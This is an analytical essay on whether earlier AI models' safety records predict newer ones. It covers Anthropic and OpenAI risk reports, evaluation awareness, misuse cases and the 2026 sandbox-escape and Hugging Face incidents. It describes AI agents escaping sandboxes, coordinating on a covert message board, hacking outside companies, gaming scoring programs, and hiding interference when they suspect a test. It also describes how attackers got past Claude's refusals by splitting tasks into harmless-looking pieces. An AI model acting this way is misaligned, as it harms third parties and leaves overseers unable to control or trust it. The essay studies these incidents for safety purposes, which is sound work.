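With 150 runs for each model, chance could shift a figure in the first column by roughly six to eight percentage points either way. Opus 4.6's rate therefore predicted Opus 4.7's extremely well. But Opus 4.8's rate was less than half of Mythos 5's, which was more than double Mythos 5.1's. Relying on the previous model's record would have led to too little caution with Mythos 5 and too much with Mythos 5.1.

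The two columns don't always change in the same direction either. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, harmful actions became more common in the hacking exercise, while attempts to leave the sandbox became less common. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as its worst production model in all these simulations, but its own chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Behaviour also didn't simply get worse with ability, since Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1, not Mythos 5, the most capable of the eight models.

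Anthropic restarted recordings of the original incidents just before a harmful step and let other models choose the next action. The results were equally mixed, and which model looked safer depended on the situation. Opus 5 avoided the harmful step every time on the Mythos 5 recording but almost never on the recording of an unreleased research model, where the much older Opus 4.6 avoided it about 85% of the time.

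Anthropic could partly explain why Mythos 5 was unusual. It had trained two versions, the first with exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It left these exercises out of the second, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. In tests at the time, the second version behaved slightly worse than the first, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and it behaved about as well as Mythos Preview. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

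Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the bad behaviour, although it never found a single root cause. It had compared the model with an earlier one on its own tests, and the results were reassuring, but it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

In another simulation, none of the eight models carried out a simplified version of the attack that OpenAI's agents had made on the company Hugging Face. But a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to *reward hack* (exploit flaws in a task to score well without doing it) carried out the attack in 38% of runs. A change in training can thus make the same underlying model behave quite differently.

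An independent set of scenarios also suggests that misbehaviour can rise or fall from one model to the next. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had each model work in a fictional AI laboratory on an experiment it had objected to, and counted how often it interfered without permission. Opus 4.5 did so in eight of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in two and Opus 4.8 in five. The drop from 13 to two is too large to be due to chance, but the rise from two to five could be.

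All of these Claude models told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models, because they developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model might have a low rate only because nobody searched as hard for a version of the scenario that would lead it to interfere.

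A test based on an older model's failures concentrates on that model's weak points, so a successor with different weak points will tend to look better than it is. Anthropic designed its capture-the-flag simulation after Mythos 5 and other models had misbehaved in similar exercises. Part of the fall from 82% to 33% may reflect that choice of test, although Mythos 5.1 also did better in most of the replays.

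Anthropic cautions that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the scenes came from an automated auditor, an AI system that invents the surroundings and actively tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users create such conditions, and it doubts that the simulations put the models in precisely the right order. These cautions apply mainly to the exact percentages. They make it hard to say that Opus 5 is better than Mythos 5.1, but they give less reason to doubt that Mythos 5 was much worse than both at this task.

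OpenAI has compared models on a much larger set of more ordinary tasks. According to Socket, a security company, OpenAI simulated over 54,000 internal programming tasks and recorded 34 instances of the more serious kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra behaved better even though it was much more capable at hacking. Socket also reports that Astra tried to attack the maintainers of open-source software in other tests, and cautions that good results in one setting do not show that the model will stay within its permitted limits elsewhere.

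### Evaluation awareness

Anthropic cautions that in every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way, which it was. In 76% of these runs by Mythos 5, the model believed the whole environment was simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In the laboratory scenario, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five. The models from other companies did so in at most two.

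A developer that relies only on a model's written reasoning can miss cases where the model suspects it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used tools for reading a model's internal activity and found that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing this down. The model also appeared to suspect tests more often than Opus 4.6 had. The 29% figure is rough because methods for reading internal activity are inexact.

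Evaluation awareness can make two models look different when they would behave identically in real use. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, *r₁* its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and *r₀* its rate when it doesn't. The test then measures

*a* × *r₁* + (1 − *a*) × *r₀*

Suppose an old and a new model both misbehave 20% of the time when they don't suspect a test and 2% of the time when they do. If the old model suspects a test in 10% of runs and the new one in 50%, the measured rate falls from 18.2% to 11%. The developer would see an improvement of about two fifths, but only because the new model suspects a test more often.

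The error can also go the other way. If models behave worse when they think the situation isn't real, as in the capture-the-flag runs, *r₁* is higher than *r₀*. With *r₁* at 40% and the other figures unchanged, the measured rate would rise from 22% to 30%. A developer can't apply a standard correction, because it would first have to know whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse in that test.

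One remedy is to separate the runs by whether the model mentioned a test, but this needs more data than researchers usually have. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in four of the eight where it didn't. Lynch and colleagues regard such small groups as weak evidence either way. Runs where the model suspected a test but didn't write that it did would also be put in the wrong group.

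Tests of ability are less distorted than tests of behaviour when a model suspects it is being tested. A model cannot finish a 32-step attack that is beyond it, so success is solid evidence of ability whether or not the model suspects a test. Failure is weaker evidence of inability because the model may have held back, and the argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability depends on failure. In tests of behaviour, both good and bad results are open to doubt.

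Developers can make their simulations more realistic, but this becomes harder as models get better at noticing small inconsistencies. Anthropic suspects that some of its models recognized that an AI system had written the human messages in its simulations. Real use avoids that problem, so simulations can't fully replace a record of real use. However, a model in real use may still think it is in a simulation. During the original incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was connected to the actual internet.

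## The record of released models and how developers have used it

Developers have cited experience with earlier releases as a reason to release stronger models since 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November, when it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was the first clear use of an incident-free record to support releasing a stronger model.

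*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored public online forums for people who were using GPT-2 to do harm or planning to. OpenAI found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by May, but no direct misuse. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. The monitoring covered almost nine months for the smallest version but only 11 weeks for the 774-million-parameter version, the one closest in size to the full model.

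This kind of monitoring reveals little about skilled attackers. A state propaganda unit does not plan its work on public forums, and OpenAI could not see what people did with a model they had downloaded. If a competent attacker was active and OpenAI had a one in ten chance of noticing, it would still have found nothing 90% of the time.

OpenAI had better evidence from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found text from each version of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI wrote that the small gain over the 774-million version made it more inclined to release the full model. The survey gave some support to the premise that the next model resembled the last, at least in how convincingly it could mislead readers. Holding the full model back also achieved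 less by then, because two outside researchers had published their own model of the same size in August.

### The misuse that OpenAI found with GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers use its next model, GPT-3, through an interface. It kept the model on its own servers, so it could see how people used it and could revoke their access. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports the results of almost two years of this arrangement. Its first author was Miles Brundage, who later objected to the burden of proof in OpenAI's account of GPT-2.

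OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3. It designed its rules and detection mainly for dangers it expected, such as misleading political content. It also found misuse it had not expected, or had not expected to be so common, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce at once because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. It then let a small number of customers generate longer text and found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

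The pilot is a good example of how to test a safeguard, because OpenAI changed one restriction, the length limit, for a few customers and watched what happened. The result gave OpenAI reason to doubt that limit but not its other controls, and it pointed to a harm that might need more attention.

The review also shows that a record can look clean because of what a developer chooses to count. If OpenAI had looked only for political disinformation, it would have missed much of the misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it could still be missing misuse, and asked what kinds of incident it might be failing to detect.

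### How severe a harm must be to count

Hoffmann (2025) wrote in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that harmful incidents had surged in recent years as people used AI more widely, and that current methods of preventing harm may be falling short. Incidents can increase simply because use does, so the surge does not show that each use has become more dangerous. But it does mean that anyone who calls the record clean has to say which harms they mean.

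A campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows how much that choice matters. The company had discovered in mid-September that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers broke into a few of the targets.

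Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got around Claude's refusals by splitting the operation into small, harmless-looking tasks and telling it that it worked for a security company running defensive tests. Claude sometimes made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. This account comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that the company had not published the technical details needed to check it.

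The table shows how the record up to the end of 2025 changes with the harm that people count.

| Harm | Record to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spam, fraud or abusive text written with a model's help | Many cases |
| A break-in in which a model did most of the work | At least one campaign |
| Mass deaths caused with a model's help | No publicly known case |

People who say that no release has led to a catastrophe are right, as the last row shows. But the early models were too weak to cause one, so counting only the worst harms makes the record cleaner but weaker as evidence. The middle row is more informative because models became able to do such work only recently, and incidents began to appear when they did.

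The espionage campaign found in September 2025, which was run mostly by AI, had a precursor. In August, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them, with a person directing the work much more closely than in the September campaign. This earlier case gave some warning, but a developer looking only for espionage run mostly by AI would have missed it. This supports the case for iterative deployment, provided the developer treats lesser incidents as evidence about more serious ones.

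Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure how much more harm people did with AI than they could have done without it. According to Anthropic, AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, at every stage of an operation. The company considers this a larger danger than AI producing large numbers of attacks on software flaws, which many commentators worry about most. Harm of this kind is spread across many ordinary crimes, so a developer that waits for one spectacular event could miss it.

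### Models without working safeguards

*Open-weight* models offer one way to tell whether a clean record is due to the model or to its safeguards. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model, run it without supervision and train away its refusals. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) trained away the refusals of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

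If people have used an open-weight model for a long time without causing a particular harm, that is evidence that safeguards against that harm add little at that level of ability. It is also a reason to question strict safeguards on an equally capable closed model, since a criminal can download the open one instead.

The comparison comes too late to help with the newest models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier, so when a developer releases a frontier model, nobody has yet used an open-weight model of the same ability. If the gap stays at four months, developers will have a year of experience with unprotected models only for abilities that frontier models reached at least 16 months earlier.

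The open-weight record is also harder to interpret. People run these models on their own machines, so no company can search the conversations for signs of an attack. Criminals may prefer a closed model despite its safeguards because it is more capable or easier to use. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 could have used an open-weight model but chose Claude. A lack of attacks with open-weight models may therefore show only that attackers used other models. The four-month gap is an overall estimate, and an open-weight model could be closer to the frontier in writing than in hacking.

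Anthropic also has some evidence from its own models, because it left one set of safeguards off by mistake. It had used classifiers to block help with biological weapons since May 2025, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Until April 2026, about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated some 133 million exchanges. Nobody noticed because the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging for review.

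Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few covered knowledge that people could use to help or to harm.

By the rule of three, 133 million exchanges without misuse put the upper bound on the misuse rate at about one in 44 million exchanges. But a person who wants a biological weapon will have many exchanges about it, so it is better to count people. With 50,000 people, the bound is about one in 17,000, which would still allow up to 6,000 such people among 100 million users. The contractors also differed from the public. Companies had hired them to do a job, and most of them probably did not know that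 the filters were off.

Anthropic gave less weight to the lack of known misuse than to the discovery that it had been wrong about its safeguards. It judged that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk of real harm. But it now thought it more likely that it had similar problems it did not know about, and it raised its February rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

### The weight Anthropic gives to earlier models

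Anthropic explains how it reasons from earlier models in a series of reports on catastrophic risk. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 gave almost the same rating for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

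The February report addresses whether Opus 4.6 might have *coherent misaligned goals*, meaning harmful aims that it pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic reasoned that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for important work, that such goals would probably have produced warning signs, and it had seen none. Because Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and ability, Anthropic concluded that the new model was very unlikely to have such goals either.

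Anthropic warned that the argument from an incident-free record, when applied to misalignment, is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe. The argument requires that the developer trained the predecessor in a similar way, that the predecessor is not dramatically less capable than the new model, and that people have looked hard for problems in it. Anthropic estimated that outside researchers' search for serious misalignment in its models was equivalent to dozens of full-time jobs.

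Anthropic also used the record to check its tests. The problems that users found in earlier models had generally shown up in testing before release. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, sometimes wrote code that passed a programmer's checks without solving the problem, both in tests and in real use. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behaved well only while being tested, their behaviour should have changed after release. Anthropic saw no major change, which gave it some reason to trust the same tests on Opus 4.6.

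A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when the developer was more likely to notice a problem. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that its training produces hidden goals. If it had an 80% chance of noticing such goals in the earlier model, the clean record lowers that probability to 2.2%, but if it had only a 20% chance, the probability falls only to 8.2%.

A long record without incidents can make people less likely to notice a problem. Anthropic's staff often had to approve commands that Claude wanted to run on their computers. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It suspected that people had grown less careful because almost none of the commands they checked were malicious. Most users also approved code changes automatically. The company also used automated monitoring, so human review was not its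 only safeguard.

Anthropic based its rating on the record of earlier models, tests of Opus 4.6, evidence that the model was poor at hiding its intentions, and safeguards that would limit the damage if the rest was wrong. It said that none of its claims about the model's goals was enough on its own. Used this way, the record helps set an initial probability, which the tests then raise or lower.

### The April and August ratings

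Anthropic gave less weight to experience with earlier models when it assessed the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), because Mythos Preview had improved on Opus 4.6 by more than earlier models had improved on their predecessors. It still counted that experience as some evidence, because it thought the parts of development that matter most for alignment had changed less than the model's abilities had.

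Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the clean record has lowered the probability of hidden goals in the old model from 10% to 2.2%. A developer could give that record less weight when judging a new model. If there is a 90% chance that the new model is like the old one in this respect, and the probability of hidden goals is otherwise 10%, the overall probability for the new model is about 3%. If the chance that the models are alike is only 50%, the overall probability is 6.1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a developer can use a weaker model's record without treating the new model as equally safe.

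Anthropic had tried to train misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its usual training did not easily produce hidden goals. But it had run those experiments on much weaker models, so it had limited confidence that the result applied to Mythos Preview. The company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but still rated its risk higher than that of previous models, because it was more capable and worked with less supervision.

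Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security while developing the model. It did not think they posed significant safety risks at this level of ability, but it wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". A developer can make such errors and still have a clean record while its models are too weak for the errors to matter.

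In August, Anthropic raised its rating. The table shows how it changed over ten months.

| Report | Main models assessed | Rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
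| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic still cited experience with earlier models as one of four grounds for thinking that the models it assessed did not have some severe, widespread misalignment that nobody knew about. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the website LessWrong, explains that this ground depends on another claim, that the models lack strong *covert capabilities*, the abilities a model would need to undermine the methods Anthropic uses to check on it. If a model could reason and act without leaving signs of misalignment, Anthropic's failure to see any would be weak evidence that the model was aligned.

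Anthropic raised the rating because several models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests that summer. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" to reflect uncertainty. According to a review by Claude that Anthropic included in the report, senior people had argued on both sides. The incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt the methods behind its earlier confidence, even though they had not involved the catastrophic harm that the rating covers.

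Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that "very low" was too optimistic and was inclined to call the risk "medium". He pointed out that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately caused misalignment alone as "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He also doubted that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, since it had found its own models' break-ins only by searching old records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. If he is right, problems in earlier models are more likely to have gone unnoticed, which weakens the argument from those models. Mowshowitz conceded that "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, which makes the disagreement hard to settle.

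He also warned of a sudden change much like Bostrom's treacherous turn. He compared it to people putting off a risky move until they are confident it will work or are about to lose the chance. Anthropic lists sudden change with scale as a limitation of its assessment.

Outsiders have had only a limited chance to check the conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review but removed nothing from it. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but still affirmed that the risk was low. The public knows less than METR did. Claude's review objected that Anthropic had removed from the published report one of the most informative incidents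 about its models' alignment.

The list of released models also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for its own programming and other work but had no plans to release it. The company said it regularly trains experimental models it does not intend to sell. Such a model can still damage the company's systems or distort its safety research, so a record that starts on release day misses some of the risk.

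### Why developers have relaxed safeguards

Developers have relaxed safeguards several times, and their stated reasons differ in how much they depend on the record of earlier use. In November 2021 OpenAI ended the GPT-3 waiting list for developers in supported countries, explaining that it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. By then it had watched people use the model for more than a year and had stopped many who misused it. That experience came from the same family of models that it was making more widely available.

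OpenAI gave a similar reason in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, but that it could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. The record was far from clean, since OpenAI had tightened the restrictions after some vulnerable users came to harm, and it proposed to loosen them because it thought it had fixed the cause.

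Nearly two weeks later OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to more than a million people. OpenAI also said that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. With so many cases, a company can tell within weeks whether a change makes the answers worse, though it is harder to find out what happened to the people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety lead who also co-wrote the GPT-3 review, argued in the *New York Times* that the public should not have to take the company's word that it had fixed the problem.

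Anthropic had a different reason for its largest relaxation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks as its models improve. Earlier versions included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. The company cited competition and the lack of regulation, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful companies could carry on.

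This argument would apply equally if the record were bad, so anyone who cites version 3.0 as a sign that experience has shown models to be safer is misreading Anthropic's reasons. The argument concerns *marginal* risk, which is the risk one company adds to what others already cause. Anthropic's reports assess this separately from *absolute* risk, which is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The difference matters because every company can make the same argument. If ten developers each add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they add two points.

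The change may still have made the record more important in practice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new policy as a plan that the company can change at any time and that relies on flexibility and a strong argument about risk. If a rule requires a certain safeguard for a certain ability, past good behaviour is irrelevant once a model has that ability. When the company instead weighs all the evidence, experience with earlier models can affect the result, and so can commercial pressure on the people weighing it.

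Developers can also relax a policy by redefining what triggers it. One of Anthropic's thresholds used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop new biological or chemical weapons. By August it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its models might give significant help but did not meet the new definition. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise nobody would dare to make strict ones. But he thinks a company should need a much stronger justification to change a rule that one of its models is about to trigger.

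Anthropic has added restrictions too. According to Mowshowitz, chief executive Dario Amodei answered critics by listing measures that had cost the company money, such as very aggressive biology filters and the delay of Mythos. A developer can tighten protection against one harm while loosening its promises about another, so neither the added restrictions nor the loosened promises show whether the company has become more or less careful overall.

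### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Reuters reported. Judging by its version number, GPT-6.1 Astra was a small step from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September and which had misbehaved less often than its predecessor in simulated programming work. Someone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to behave at least as well.

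The decision is a good example of how to weigh experience with an earlier model against tests of a new one. Experience with GPT-6 Astra could reasonably make OpenAI optimistic about the next version, but the bad result from testing that version deserved more weight. A good result would have been weaker evidence, because a model can pass a test by recognizing that it is being tested.

OpenAI has also proposed that developers make a safety case before they train a frontier model. Waiting until release can be too late, because a company may use a model heavily without ever releasing it, as Anthropic did with Model 2. A model that acts during training can also cause harm before anyone has finished testing it.

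A developer cannot test a model before training it, so any advance argument that training will be safe must rely partly on earlier models, whose record may not carry over. The developer can reduce this dependence by predicting how capable the model should be at each stage of training, testing it along the way, and stopping if it exceeds the forecast. It can also design the sandbox and monitoring on the assumption that the forecast is wrong, and have skilled attackers try to break out before training starts. The safety argument could then hold even if the model behaved unexpectedly, as long as the model was no better at escaping than the people who tested the sandbox.

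## The 2026 incidents as a test of the argument

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped restricted environments and, in several cases, broken into other organizations' computers. All of this happened during training, testing or internal use, so it would not appear in a record that covers only what customers do with released models. But both companies had long experience with weaker models by then, and the incidents show how much that experience would have helped them predict what happened.

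### OpenAI's long-horizon model

On 20 July OpenAI described problems with a long-horizon model, built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new model often kept trying. In one test it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the test's public instructions, which were to post on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model found a way out within about an hour.

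Until then the sandbox had looked reliable, partly because earlier models gave up. An escape requires both a persistent model and a weakness for it to find, and a record without escapes doesn't show which of the two was missing. Suppose earlier models persisted in one run in 1,000, and the sandbox failed half the time when they did. OpenAI would have seen one escape in 2,000 runs. A model that always persisted would escape the same sandbox in half its runs.

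The escape did little damage, but OpenAI could not fully undo it. Although OpenAI quickly closed the post on GitHub, other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

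One of the misses that OpenAI judged minor was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so only its outcome was minor. A developer that grades such events by outcome alone will underrate those that were harmless by luck.

OpenAI took the episode as support for iterative deployment, because limited access and monitoring let it fix the problem before more people used the model. This seems right, but it doesn't support relaxing safeguards because earlier models stayed within their limits. If the company had expected the new model to stop at the sandbox's limits as its predecessors did, it might have dropped the monitoring or given everyone access from the start. It would then have found the same problem later, with more people exposed to it.

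Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing such a candid account, but thought it had not fixed the cause. He believed the model put finishing the task above its instructions and its user's obvious wishes, and still did so when OpenAI restored access. He doubted that it had simply forgotten its instructions. He argued that iterative deployment can work if the developer uses it to find the underlying problem, but that a developer that keeps patching individual instances is "sitting on a time bomb". He expected smarter models to find new ways out after OpenAI had closed the known ones.

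OpenAI tried to change the model's behaviour as well as contain it, and reported that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. Whether this answers Mowshowitz's objection depends on how often the model still tries to get round its limits. If a monitor stops 99 attempts in 100, a model that makes 1,000 attempts a month gets through about ten times. If training cuts the attempts to ten a month, the same monitor lets one through about every ten months, and the developer faces less risk if the next model is harder to stop. OpenAI's replays measured how much the safeguards caught rather than how often the model tried, so they don't answer his objection.

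### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident the next day. It had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using many *agents*, copies of a model that act on their own with software tools. It had turned off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the agents away from real systems. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

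In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. Its chronology shows that agents had been exceeding their limits for weeks before the breach and that people at OpenAI had noticed some of it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training runs and used a shared internal service as a message board | An internal team saw some of this |
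| 27 June | Probed the internal network during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they had taken over | Responders took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | |
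| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to the link with Hugging Face, and it stopped the tests |

OpenAI also invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to study the agents' behaviour, and they published their findings for METR and Redwood Research as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating. They broke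 into Hugging Face to get better scores.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either by luck or because a last barrier held. On 7 July, nobody at OpenAI knew of any serious harm to an outside company from these tests, so a count of harms alone would have made the testing programme look safe. That count would have left out two or three near misses in six weeks, depending on whether the June alert and the July takeover count as one.

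Staff came closest to treating a near miss as a success in their decision of 27 June. They had traced the alert to a hacking test and knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but they let the test continue. Because the test was meant to produce hacking, they may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working.

In early July OpenAI took the damaged service offline, tightened access to it and told the vendor about the flaw, but it resumed testing within two days. It had treated the incident mainly as a software fault. The agents still had reason to look for ways out, because many of their tasks were impossible, and they found another one the day after testing resumed. Mowshowitz had warned about this in the case of the long-horizon model.

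OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or see why it mattered. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The information that one team had in late May and on-call staff had in June therefore did not change the company's decisions. Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), complained that OpenAI had reflected too little on its decision-making and safety culture. Without that reflection, it is hard to tell to what extent staff thought the barriers had held and to what extent they lacked the full picture. Misplaced trust in barriers is well known from other industries, and a lack of information calls for a different remedy.

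Experience with released models would not have helped much either. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an unreleased research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had both increased during the runs that produced the models involved. The models' size did not reveal these changes.

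OpenAI made a related point in defence of its next release, GPT-6 Astra. On 19 July, agents running a different research model had gained control of some internal systems. OpenAI stressed that although the two models belonged to the same family, they had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. This is a fair reason not to assume that Astra would do the same, but also not to assume that it would be safe if its relatives had behaved well.

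### What the reduced safeguards show

Defenders of the argument from an incident-free record can reply that the Hugging Face breach is weak evidence about released models, which run with more safeguards and do more ordinary work. The tests were indeed unusual. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also let some agents work far longer than its products allow, and agents were more likely to join in when they were allowed to work for longer.

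After the breach, OpenAI tested what its product safeguards would have changed. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its released models reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A separate model that reviews risky actions in its programming product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

If these results hold up, people can keep most of their confidence in the released products, but they have less reason to think that OpenAI could relax the safeguards. The products' record comes from use with those safeguards in place, and the breach and OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the underlying hazard is large, at least for models with long, difficult tasks and access to software tools. If the same hundredfold reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack, about seven would still have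 taken part, though the true number could be quite different because the agents recruited one another.

The independent investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the investigation's terms and restricted its scope to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The article also says the agents hacked for two months without anyone realizing, which conflicts with OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May and June. The researchers had six days on site and too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part.

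Wijk told the newspaper that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. Even after a serious incident, people may therefore have only a partial record of how the models behaved.

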